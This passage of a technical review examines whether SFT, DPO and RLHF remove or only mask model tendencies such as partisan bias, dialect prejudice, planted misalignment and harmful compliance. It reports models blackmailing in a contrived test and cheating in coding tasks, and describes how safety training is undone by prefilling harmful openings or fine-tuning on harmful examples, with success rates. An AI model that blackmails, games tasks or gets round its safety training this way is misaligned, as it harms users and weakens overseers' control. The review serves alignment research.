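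The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. All began with SFT, and some then had DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above their average more likely. To score a model, the researchers took the questions on which it gave either group's majority answer and calculated the share on which its answer matched the first group's.

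Training exaggerated the imbalances in the data. On questions whose paraphrases had appeared in training, the Llama model's agreement with the larger side in the party data averaged about 12 points further from an even split than the data was. Part of this could come from counting only a model's most probable answer, since a model that gives one answer a 60% probability would be scored as choosing it every time. But the exaggeration remained when the researchers used the full probabilities.

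In their main test of whether further training removes partisan bias, Liu and colleagues used SFT to make 11 versions of the Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. They then trained each version further on every data mixture. A second round of SFT brought all 11 to an even split when the new data was 40 to 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and DPO brought the most partisan ones back to an even split only when a clear majority of the data favoured the opposing side.

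This difference follows from the two loss functions. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so evenly split data moves every model towards 50%. At DPO's optimum, the model's odds equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on β and on how often each answer wins. With balanced pairs the factor is 1, so even perfect training would leave the preference unchanged. To bring odds of 99 to 1 back to even, the opposing answer would have to win 61% of comparisons at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.5. To neutralise a preference with DPO, a developer therefore has to know how strong it is, whereas SFT requires only balanced data.

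The paths that combined DPO and GRPO preserved the original preference most. From some starting points, no mixture in the last stage could restore an even split. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of the combination, but it may instead come from repeated training on the original partisan mixture, which every stage before the last used. In a three-stage path, the model had learned the preference twice before the researchers tried to remove it, rather than once as in a two-stage path.

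They also tested how easily the models' final preferences could be reversed by fine-tuning on the opposing party's answers. Among models that had been through three stages, those that started out Republican and ended up Democratic switched on 83% of the questions tested, compared with 41% for those that started out neutral and ended up Democratic. By this test, the old Republican preference had been masked, since it returned more readily than a Republican preference formed in models that had never had one. The gap was much smaller after two stages (37% against 29%), and it disappeared for models that ended up Republican. These averages pool models trained with SFT, DPO and GRPO, so they don't show the effect of DPO alone.

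All of these preferences came from SFT. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure what the base models had learned in pretraining, because those models picked the first option on at least 95% of questions, whatever it was. A preference just learned from thousands of similar examples may be easier or harder to cancel than one learned from examples spread across a pretraining corpus. But the argument about balanced pairs applies to both, because it depends only on the reference model's odds, wherever they came from.

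### Values that SFT data carries indirectly

SFT also seems to matter most for safety in at least one family of leading models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only the usual SFT after pretraining. The production models had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models behaved similarly in alignment dilemmas, on harmful requests, and in programming tasks where they could cheat.

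The researchers had not expected this result and don't claim that it holds for other model families. They don't mention DPO in their comparison. They credit pretraining and SFT jointly, so their result rules out a large role for the later stages but doesn't show how much each of the first two contributed.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that filtering out the SFT examples that display a bad trait often works surprisingly poorly, though it should remove the trait if those examples were its only source. The traits examined include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

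Liu and colleagues found one way a value could get past a filter. They had partisan models answer ordinary test questions that didn't ask for an opinion, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The small models shifted towards their teacher's side in every combination they tried. Developers often use an older model to write SFT examples for a new one, and a filter that looks for visible signs of a trait would pass data like this. Whether this kind of transfer explains the failures with Gemini is an open question.

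### A failure that fell only at DPO

In at least one case, the rate of an unwanted behaviour didn't fall during SFT but fell sharply during DPO. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) study what they call goal displacement, where a model offers warmth and reassurance in place of the help someone asked for. Suppose a frightened person with type 1 diabetes has lost their health insurance. A good answer acknowledges the fear and explains where to get cheap insulin, while a displaced answer only tells them that they are not alone. To score an answer, raters ignore the purely supportive sentences and judge whether the rest would still be a useful reply.

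Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios of four types, depending on whether the user faces a hard practical constraint and whether the user is distressed. They ran the scenarios on three published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, taken after pretraining, SFT and DPO. The table shows the share of answers that failed.

| Type of scenario | Number | Base model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and distress | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
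| Constraint only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Distress only | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |

In scenarios with both a constraint and distress, there were 34 failures both before and after SFT, and DPO cut them to 9. When the user was distressed but wanted only comfort, the model made the opposite mistake of giving unwanted advice, and nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. Ariel and Laban think this improvement has little to do with empathy. The base model often didn't write a conversational reply at all, and SFT taught it to.

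The overall rate stayed at 52.3%, but the results for individual scenarios were less stable. The reported statistical test compares the two checkpoints scenario by scenario, and its p-value of 0.85 implies that about 28 of the 65 scenarios changed category, half in each direction. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each checkpoint gave only one answer per scenario. Equal rates also don't establish that SFT left the original tendency alone, because a base model that fails by rambling would receive the same score as an SFT model that fails by consoling.

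Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored these answers. In a smaller check, Ariel and Laban scored 25 answers from each checkpoint. By their average rating, 24% of the base model's answers failed, compared with 32% of the SFT model's and 4% of the DPO model's. This check also showed a drop in failures at DPO, although the sample was small and deliberately included many failures.

This result is compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' findings. People who compare two answers to a request for help are likely to prefer the one that helps, so ordinary preference pairs may directly discourage goal displacement, whereas they rarely discourage a view on immigration. This explanation is a guess, because Ariel and Laban did not examine the preference pairs used for OLMo-2.

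### What a comparison between stages leaves open

Ariel and Laban say only that preference training is associated with the drop. SFT and DPO stages differ in their prompts, answers and learning rate as well as their loss, and any of these could explain why a failure becomes rarer between two checkpoints. For example, the chosen answers in the DPO data might be better than the answers in the SFT data, in which case more SFT on the chosen answers would also have made the failure rarer.

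A controlled experiment changes one of these things at a time. Researchers can test whether the contrast between answers matters by continuing SFT on the chosen answers alone, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they measured what DPO added to Olmo 3's abilities. They can test whether the labels matter by reversing them, as Bhatia and colleagues did. Nobody has published either control for goal displacement in OLMo-2.

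The order of the stages also affects how much each seems to do. If SFT has already removed most of a failure, DPO has little left to remove. Liu and colleagues trained models with the same methods in different orders and found that the models exaggerated the data's imbalance least when GRPO came after DPO, and still exaggerated it strongly when DPO came last. They suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its samples hardly vary, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. A single sequence of checkpoints can't show how much of a stage's effect depends on the model it receives.

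### Dialect prejudice and cognitive biases

The best-known evidence that feedback training can hide a social bias concerns prejudice against speakers of African American English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in that dialect and one in standard American English, without mentioning race. They then compared the traits, jobs and criminal verdicts the models associated with each speaker.

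The models linked the dialect to strongly negative stereotypes. They were more likely to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, to convict them or sentence them to death. When the researchers asked openly about Black people, the models' associations were much more favourable. Training on human feedback had made these overt stereotypes more favourable but had no clear effect on the covert ones linked to dialect.

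By the four tests, this looks like masking, because the bias became rarer on direct questions about race but survived a change in the form of the prompt. A likely reason is that raters notice an openly racist answer and mark it down, while few preference pairs show how a model treats someone who writes "he be working" instead of "he is usually working". The feedback training was RLHF, not DPO. The evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which differ in more than feedback training, a weakness shared with other comparisons between checkpoints. It is reasonable to expect a similar outcome from DPO on similar preference data, but this experiment didn't test that.

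In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a better-controlled design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people also make, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's instruction data and repeated the training with different random seeds to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance. Across more than 30 biases, models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared only their fine-tuning data.

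This seems to contradict *Value Drifts*, where the outcome depended on the SFT data. The content of the datasets may explain the difference. WildChat and Alpaca include many answers that take or avoid a side on public questions, which a model can copy. General instruction data has few examples of someone resisting a misleading description of a medical treatment, so fine-tuning on it is unlikely to change how a model handles one. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning and did not test whether DPO would change these biases.

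Results about political opinions also can't be assumed to apply to stereotypes. Liu and colleagues, whose training did include DPO, tested their models on three benchmarks of social bias, and the scores didn't consistently follow the models' political, educational or religious leanings. A model can therefore become more partisan without becoming measurably more prejudiced, and training it to answer survey questions even-handedly may not reduce its stereotypes.

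### Repeated rounds of DPO

Developers sometimes run preference training several times, with each round using answers from the latest model. If that model has a slight tendency to flatter, say, repeated training might strengthen it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with deliberately planted traits. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.)

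The DPO experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and four traits: superstitious optimism about luck, a mystical and effusive tone, misalignment, and contempt for humanity. The first round used 100 pairs in which the chosen answer displayed the trait and the rejected one came from the original model. In each later round, the chosen answers came from the previous round's model, and the rejected answers still came from the original model. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait on 12 everyday questions.

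When each round continued from the previous model, the mystical tone and the belief in luck became much stronger, sometimes extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly increased. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly didn't grow. The exception was a run with more data and a constant learning rate, where the score stopped rising after the second round.

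The reference model explains much of the difference. Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each round as the reference, so in the continuing version the anchor moved along with the model. Suppose that every round rewards the same things and reaches its optimum. After k rounds, the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

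where π₀ is the original model. This is what a single round would give with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.4 allow as much change as one round at 0.08, although the penalty looks equally strong in each. Restarting from the original model applies the exponential only once.

In the supervised fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, each new model copied the last one's answers, and the traits mostly faded or stayed level. With synthetic documents, the traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and the text in those runs usually became less coherent. The models in the continuing DPO runs mostly kept high coherence scores, so a developer would be less likely to notice the problem from the quality of the text. However, sentences became very short in the mystical-tone run that the researchers examined most closely.

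Some of the growth comes from the set-up, because in every pair the newer model's answer is preferred to the original's. This represents users who always favour the latest version, but real users might tire of a trait once it became obvious. The traits were also planted, and the datasets were tiny. A single DPO stage, such as the one in Olmo 3, is closer to one round of this experiment than to the whole sequence.

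In the runs on luck and the mystical tone, the models' trait scores on the 12 questions were close to the original model's in the early rounds, but their answers still differed enough for later rounds to build on. A low score after one round of DPO is therefore weak evidence that a model will still score low after several more.

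## Can suppressed tendencies be brought back?

Researchers have used unusual prompts or further training (the second and third tests of removal) to bring back many behaviours that safety training had suppressed, often with little effort. However, most experiments used SFT or RLHF rather than DPO, and few included a model that had never had the behaviour. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the model has recovered a behaviour or learned it from scratch.

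### The compression argument for elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They reach this conclusion by treating a model as a way of compressing text:

1. A model that predicts text well can also store it in few bits. A standard coding method needs about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a lower training loss means a shorter code.
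2. A model has a limited number of parameters, so it can't encode every dataset perfectly.
3. Suppose it has to encode three datasets together: a huge pretraining corpus, a much smaller alignment dataset, and a still smaller dataset from later fine-tuning. The best code follows the frequencies in the mixture, where each dataset counts in proportion to its size.
4. As the third dataset grows, the mixture shifts, and so does the model's compression of the other two.

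Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and l the size of the new data divided by that of the alignment data. The theorem states that, for large k and small l,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The alignment data is therefore affected about k times as strongly as the pretraining data. For Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and roughly 4 billion of SFT, k would be about 1,500. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring takes up most of the stretch.

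The theorem depends on assumptions that real training doesn't meet. The most important is that the model learns from all three datasets at once. Developers train on them in sequence, and recent data can then have far more influence than its size suggests. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding misaligned documents at the end of training changed the base model more than spreading ten times as many throughout. The proof also treats the datasets as statistically independent, although pretraining and alignment data share a language and many subjects, and it assumes that their frequencies all follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

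Even the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper defines γ as a constant minus the length of the code, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the text describes lower values as better. If the formula is right, the theorem's positive derivatives mean that unrelated new data slightly improves the model's fit to the alignment data. This can happen in such a mixture because unrelated data evens out the frequencies and makes the small dataset less surprising. The theorem therefore supports a claim about the relative size of two changes, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuned models revert to pretraining.

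### Resistance and rebound

The experiments provide more direct evidence. Ji and colleagues use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and "rebound" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly to that behaviour.

To test resistance to fine-tuning, researchers ran supervised fine-tuning on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved three checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards), and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied a great deal. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B had a loss of 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards, while in another comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

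A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easier to change. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, and an earlier checkpoint may write more predictable text. All three checkpoints had already been through some SFT, so the test didn't include a return to the pretrained model.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores, but those scores fell faster and ended up worse. A higher starting point could explain the steeper fall, but not the worse final score. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

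These experiments don't show whether DPO's effects rebound. The main tests used SFT in both directions. Ji and colleagues used DPO only in an appendix experiment, to train models towards negative reviews after SFT had trained them towards positive ones. They conclude that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect elasticity, but they never used DPO for the training that was later reversed.

The second round of training also directly opposed the first. A model trained on unsafe answers should become less safe whether or not it tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour. Training on data unrelated to safety would be a better test of that tendency.

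### Later tests of elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran that test with supervised fine-tuning in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to answer safely, then trained them on the general instructions in Alpaca. Safety declined even though the Alpaca data didn't contradict the safety training. It declined faster when the safe answers had followed a fixed template than when they had varied in style.

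Their theory explains why variety should matter. Let s be the probability that the model's answer will turn out to be aligned, p⁺ the distribution of the next token in aligned answers, p⁻ the distribution in other answers, and q the distribution in the new training data. In the simplest version, a small training step changes the rate of aligned answers in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\Big[(p^+-p^-)\cdot q\;-\;s\,\lVert p^+\rVert^2+(1-s)\,\lVert p^-\rVert^2\Big]$$

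The term with q is the pull of the new data, and the other two are the rebound. When s is close to 1, the rebound is roughly −‖p⁺‖², minus the sum of the squared token probabilities. This sum is 1 if every aligned answer starts with the same token, but only 0.1 if ten first tokens are equally common. A stock refusal therefore rebounds more strongly than a varied set of refusals.

This formula doesn't refer to pretraining. When s is close to 0, the rebound changes sign and pushes the model towards aligned answers. Huang and colleagues also observed this in models they had first made broadly misaligned, which lost most of the misalignment after a few steps of SFT on harmless answers. The rebound therefore isn't specific to tendencies learned in pretraining.

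Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, come closer to measuring a return to the pretrained model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained with both SFT and DPO, on 3,000 harmless examples. Examples that produced the largest gradients left the model closer to its pretrained version (a divergence of 0.51) than examples with moderate gradients did (0.68). Compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the largest-gradient examples and to 4.9% with the moderate-gradient ones. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

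So fine-tuning on some harmless data leaves a model less safe and closer to its pretrained version than fine-tuning on other harmless data does. But Bach and colleagues don't report how far the models diverged from their pretrained versions before fine-tuning, so the figures can't show that either set of examples moved a model back. The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, and a model that learns to answer tersely might stop writing its usual refusals for that reason alone. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed towards the pretrained weights. They found modest correlations in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and they call this evidence preliminary.

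### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training may also be easy to undo because it changes little of each answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the token-by-token predictions of chat models and their base models on harmful answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

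A base model can already continue a refusal that someone else has started. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a safety benchmark. When Qi and colleagues made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers just by making such openings common. Llama 2 7B Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its answers on the benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

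When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the chat model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Other ways of getting round safety training, such as adding text to the prompt or sampling many answers with unusual settings, may also work because they make the model less likely to open with its usual refusal.

The DPO loss allows this shortcut. The change in an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

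$$\Delta_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

Lowering the first token's log-probability by 20 reduces the loss as much as lowering each of 20 tokens' log-probabilities by 1. In the first case, the model almost never begins the harmful answer, but once the answer has begun, the model continues it as it would have before training.

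Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why both SFT and DPO should favour early tokens. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 10% in a base model, which gives a gradient of 0.9, while a later word that follows almost automatically might have a probability of 99%, which gives 0.01. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so parameters that affect them receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

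The formal result from Lyu and colleagues applies only at the start of training and requires the base model to be nearly certain of each later token. They measured an average probability of around 0.5 for later tokens in two Llama models, and at that level their bound is too loose to be informative. The argument makes a bias towards early tokens plausible, but it doesn't show how strong the bias is under DPO.

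Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training deeper into the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with an answer that began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. General quality hardly changed. The method protected the model much less against further training on harmful examples, which could still make it unsafe, although in several cases less so than before.

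Qi and colleagues tried a different remedy, changing the fine-tuning loss so that the model's predictions for the first five tokens of its response could not change much. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. This could work for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but it would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because they could train it with a different loss.

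### How deep DPO reaches

Qi and colleagues studied finished chat models, so their results don't isolate the effect of DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested DPO directly in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with three chat models whose refusals other people had disabled, and ran DPO on pairs of answers in which the safe one was chosen and the unsafe one rejected.

They also tried a staged version, which sorts the pairs by whether the untrained model's own answer is closer to the safe answer or the unsafe one. It introduces the easier pairs first and replaces the reference model after each of three stages. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of requests, and the share when the answer already had a harmful opening.

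| Test | Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Before DPO | 92% | 89% | 74% |
| Harmful requests | Standard DPO | 22% | 38% | 10% |
| Harmful requests | Staged DPO | 14% | 13% | 3% |
| Harmful opening in place | Before DPO | 88% | 89% | 82% |
| Harmful opening in place | Standard DPO | 42% | 60% | 34% |
| Harmful opening in place | Staged DPO | 29% | 24% | 15% |

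Standard DPO gave much less protection once a harmful answer had begun, as the theory of shallow training predicts, but its effect still went well beyond the first few tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of recorded unsafe answers, it lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, equivalent to making each token about 27 times less likely. The staged version lowered it by an average of 9.0 per token.

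These results seem to conflict, since a model that has become so unlikely to write the recorded answers should rarely continue them. The model may be continuing them in different words. The measurement covers only the exact tokens of the unsafe answers in the data, and DPO doesn't control which other responses gain the probability those answers lose.

The staged version's advantage doesn't come only from replacing the reference model between stages, which allows more total change. An earlier method did the same but shuffled the pairs within each stage, and it did worse on every test in the table. Still, all three models had learned to refuse before someone disabled their refusals, so DPO may have been reviving that behaviour, which could be easier than teaching it to a base model.

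Standard DPO also did worse on unfamiliar subjects, leaving 29.7% of answers harmful in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% in better-covered ones. Public datasets may leave larger gaps, because many of their pairs don't contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. Kumar and colleagues checked part of HH-RLHF with an automatic judge, which rated 87.2% of the rejected answers as safe. They removed such pairs before training, but other studies that use the dataset may not have.

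A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's hidden states at that point. Harmful and harmless answers were easier to tell apart from these states the further the answer had gone. They were much harder to tell apart from the hidden states at the ordinary tokens around the marker. These models seem to continue deep into a harmful answer partly because they don't use information they already have.

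### What a fast return proves

Further training can undo safety training very quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The tendency to comply may have been there all along, but the examples also teach compliance. As with forgotten facts, a fast return is evidence of masking only if a model that never had the tendency would have learned it more slowly.

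For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models without text on dual-use biology, which allows this comparison for knowledge. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from the final stage. The researchers also used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, to suppress the same knowledge in copies of an unfiltered model after pretraining.

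On ordinary questions, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. But in further training on 305 million tokens of the filtered-out biology, the filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text gave an even clearer result. It quickly restored the biology knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. The text evidently didn't teach the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must already have had them, and circuit breaking had only masked them. The study did not test DPO.

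The same control gave a different result for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to make harmful through fine-tuning than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for propensities that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity or trying to comply with harmful requests.

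If that is right, the retraining test is much less informative about tendencies than about facts. A model can learn to comply with harmful requests from a few examples because it already knows how to follow instructions, so learning quickly is weak evidence that it complied before safety training. The filters may also have missed enough harmful text for the filtered models to learn the tendency, in which case they aren't a true control. The experiment that reactivated toxic neurons in GPT-2 had no filtered model for comparison.

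Researchers can get a better control by creating the tendency themselves. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as at the start, and trained them towards it again. The longer the first round was, the faster the behaviour came back. This held for safe answers, misaligned answers and the tone of film reviews. Because the models had matching scores before the last round, the difference in speed must come from something the scores didn't measure.

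This is good evidence of masking, but all of the training was SFT and the behaviours didn't come from pretraining. In an experiment that pooled SFT, DPO and GRPO, the partisan preferences that Liu and colleagues tried to remove also returned more readily in some models that had held them before. Other results are evidence against masking. Backdoored models that had been through clean DPO responded to a later attack much like a model that had never had a backdoor, and Tice and colleagues found that neutral fine-tuning did not bring back the choices their models had made before post-training. Whether DPO masks a tendency therefore seems to depend on the tendency and the training data. To settle the question for toxicity, researchers would have to run DPO on an ordinary base model, retrain it on toxic text, and compare how quickly it becomes toxic with how quickly a model pretrained without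 such text does.

### Recovering variety

Preference training can also suppress a tendency that users want. A base model asked for the same joke many times will write many different ones, while a chat model may repeat a few. In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported that RLHF made models' answers less varied than SFT did. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites that result and describes attempts to reduce the loss of variety. In one, researchers replaced the KL divergence in DPO and PPO with other measures of distance, which preserved more variety but somewhat reduced alignment.

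Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss to the raters in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). They argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, even among equally good answers. Suppose that the reward includes a bonus of α log π_ref(y|x) for familiarity. The formula for DPO's optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

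where r is now the reward for everything else. Take three equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the probabilities become 95%, 4.4% and 0.4%. The less common jokes almost disappear from a small sample, but the optimum keeps all three in the same order, and anyone who knew the exponent could calculate the original probabilities. In this idealised case, the training hides variety without destroying the information behind it.

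Their method asks the model for several answers in one reply, each with an estimated probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. They also tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model family trained with SFT and then DPO. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score fell from about 45% in the base model to 21% after SFT and 11% after DPO. When asked for several answers with probabilities, the DPO model scored about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's level.

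The model could therefore still produce much of the variety after DPO. But the two scores measure slightly different things, because a model writing five jokes in one reply can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate samples. The prompt also explicitly asks for variety, so the result shows that the model kept the capability. Its propensity to vary its answers did change, since users who ask an ordinary question still get the narrower range.

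The remaining third may be gone, or a better prompt might recover it. The figure is also a poor guide to how much of an unwanted tendency would return, because variety shrank as a side effect of training for other qualities, and most of the loss in Tülu 3 happened during SFT. DPO may suppress a tendency more thoroughly when the preference pairs oppose it.

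## Does reinforcement learning from feedback change more than DPO does?

In theory, RLHF and DPO aim for the same final model, whose probabilities include the reference model's as a factor. In practice, RLHF trains on answers that the model writes during training, so it can make bad answers less likely even when no preference pair contains them. Experiments show that this usually produces better answers. Very few experiments test whether RLHF removes an unwanted tendency more thoroughly than DPO does, and RLHF can also hide a tendency without removing it.

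### One step of RLHF

RLHF can use the same preference pairs as DPO, but it first trains a reward model R on them. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the usual loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss with R in place of βΔ, where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. Training the language model then repeats four operations:

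1. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The training program subtracts a KL penalty, βΔ(x, y), which is large if the answer has become much more probable than it was under the reference model.
4. The program compares the result with a baseline b(x). It makes the answer more probable if the result is above the baseline and less probable if it is below.

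On average, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-\beta\Delta_\theta(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

PPO trains an extra network to predict the baseline, and limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. GRPO uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so GRPO reinforces the first answer, discourages the last and does neither to the other two.

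Writing new answers throughout training is slow, and PPO also has to run the reward model and the baseline network. DPO avoids these costs.

### When RLHF and DPO share an optimum

Because the two losses have the same form, fitting a reward model and then finding the best language model for it should give the same result as DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this under three conditions. The reward model and the language model must be able to express the same reward functions, the language model must be able to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. This equivalence doesn't depend on how much preference data there is or which answers it covers.

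Under these conditions, RLHF removes no more than DPO, and it too leaves a tendency unchanged if the reward model is indifferent to it.

Swamy and colleagues point out that RLHF's practical advantage is puzzling. A reward model trained on a set of preferences can't contain more information about those preferences than the data does, and sampling more answers from the language model adds no human judgements.

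### A bad answer that no pair contains

The conditions fail most clearly when the preference data covers few of the possible answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model can minimise DPO's loss while giving an answer outside the data 90% of the time, although the reference model never gives that answer. RLHF rules this out because its KL penalty for such an answer is infinite.

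A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is finite. If an answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 90%, the penalty at β = 0.5 is 3.4 points of reward. If the reward model overrated the answer by more than that, RLHF could still make it common. RLHF therefore limits the damage from missing data, but it relies on the reward model's estimates for answers outside the data.

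Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the KL penalty in PPO kept their probabilities low. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that DPO and IPO can fail unless the preference data covers every answer the model might give. RLHF needs less coverage because it computes the KL penalty on answers the model has just written.

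The preference data might omit an insult that the model sometimes gives. Suppose the reference model gives a polite answer 50% of the time, one insult 30% and a different insult 20%. If the preference data compares only the polite answer with the first insult, DPO can affect the second insult only through generalisation.

RLHF can sample the second insult and score it. If the reward model scores both insults 2 points below the polite answer, then at β = 0.5 the second insult's probability falls from 20% to 0.7% at the optimum. If the reward model fails to detect the second insult and scores it as highly as the polite answer, that probability rises to 28%.

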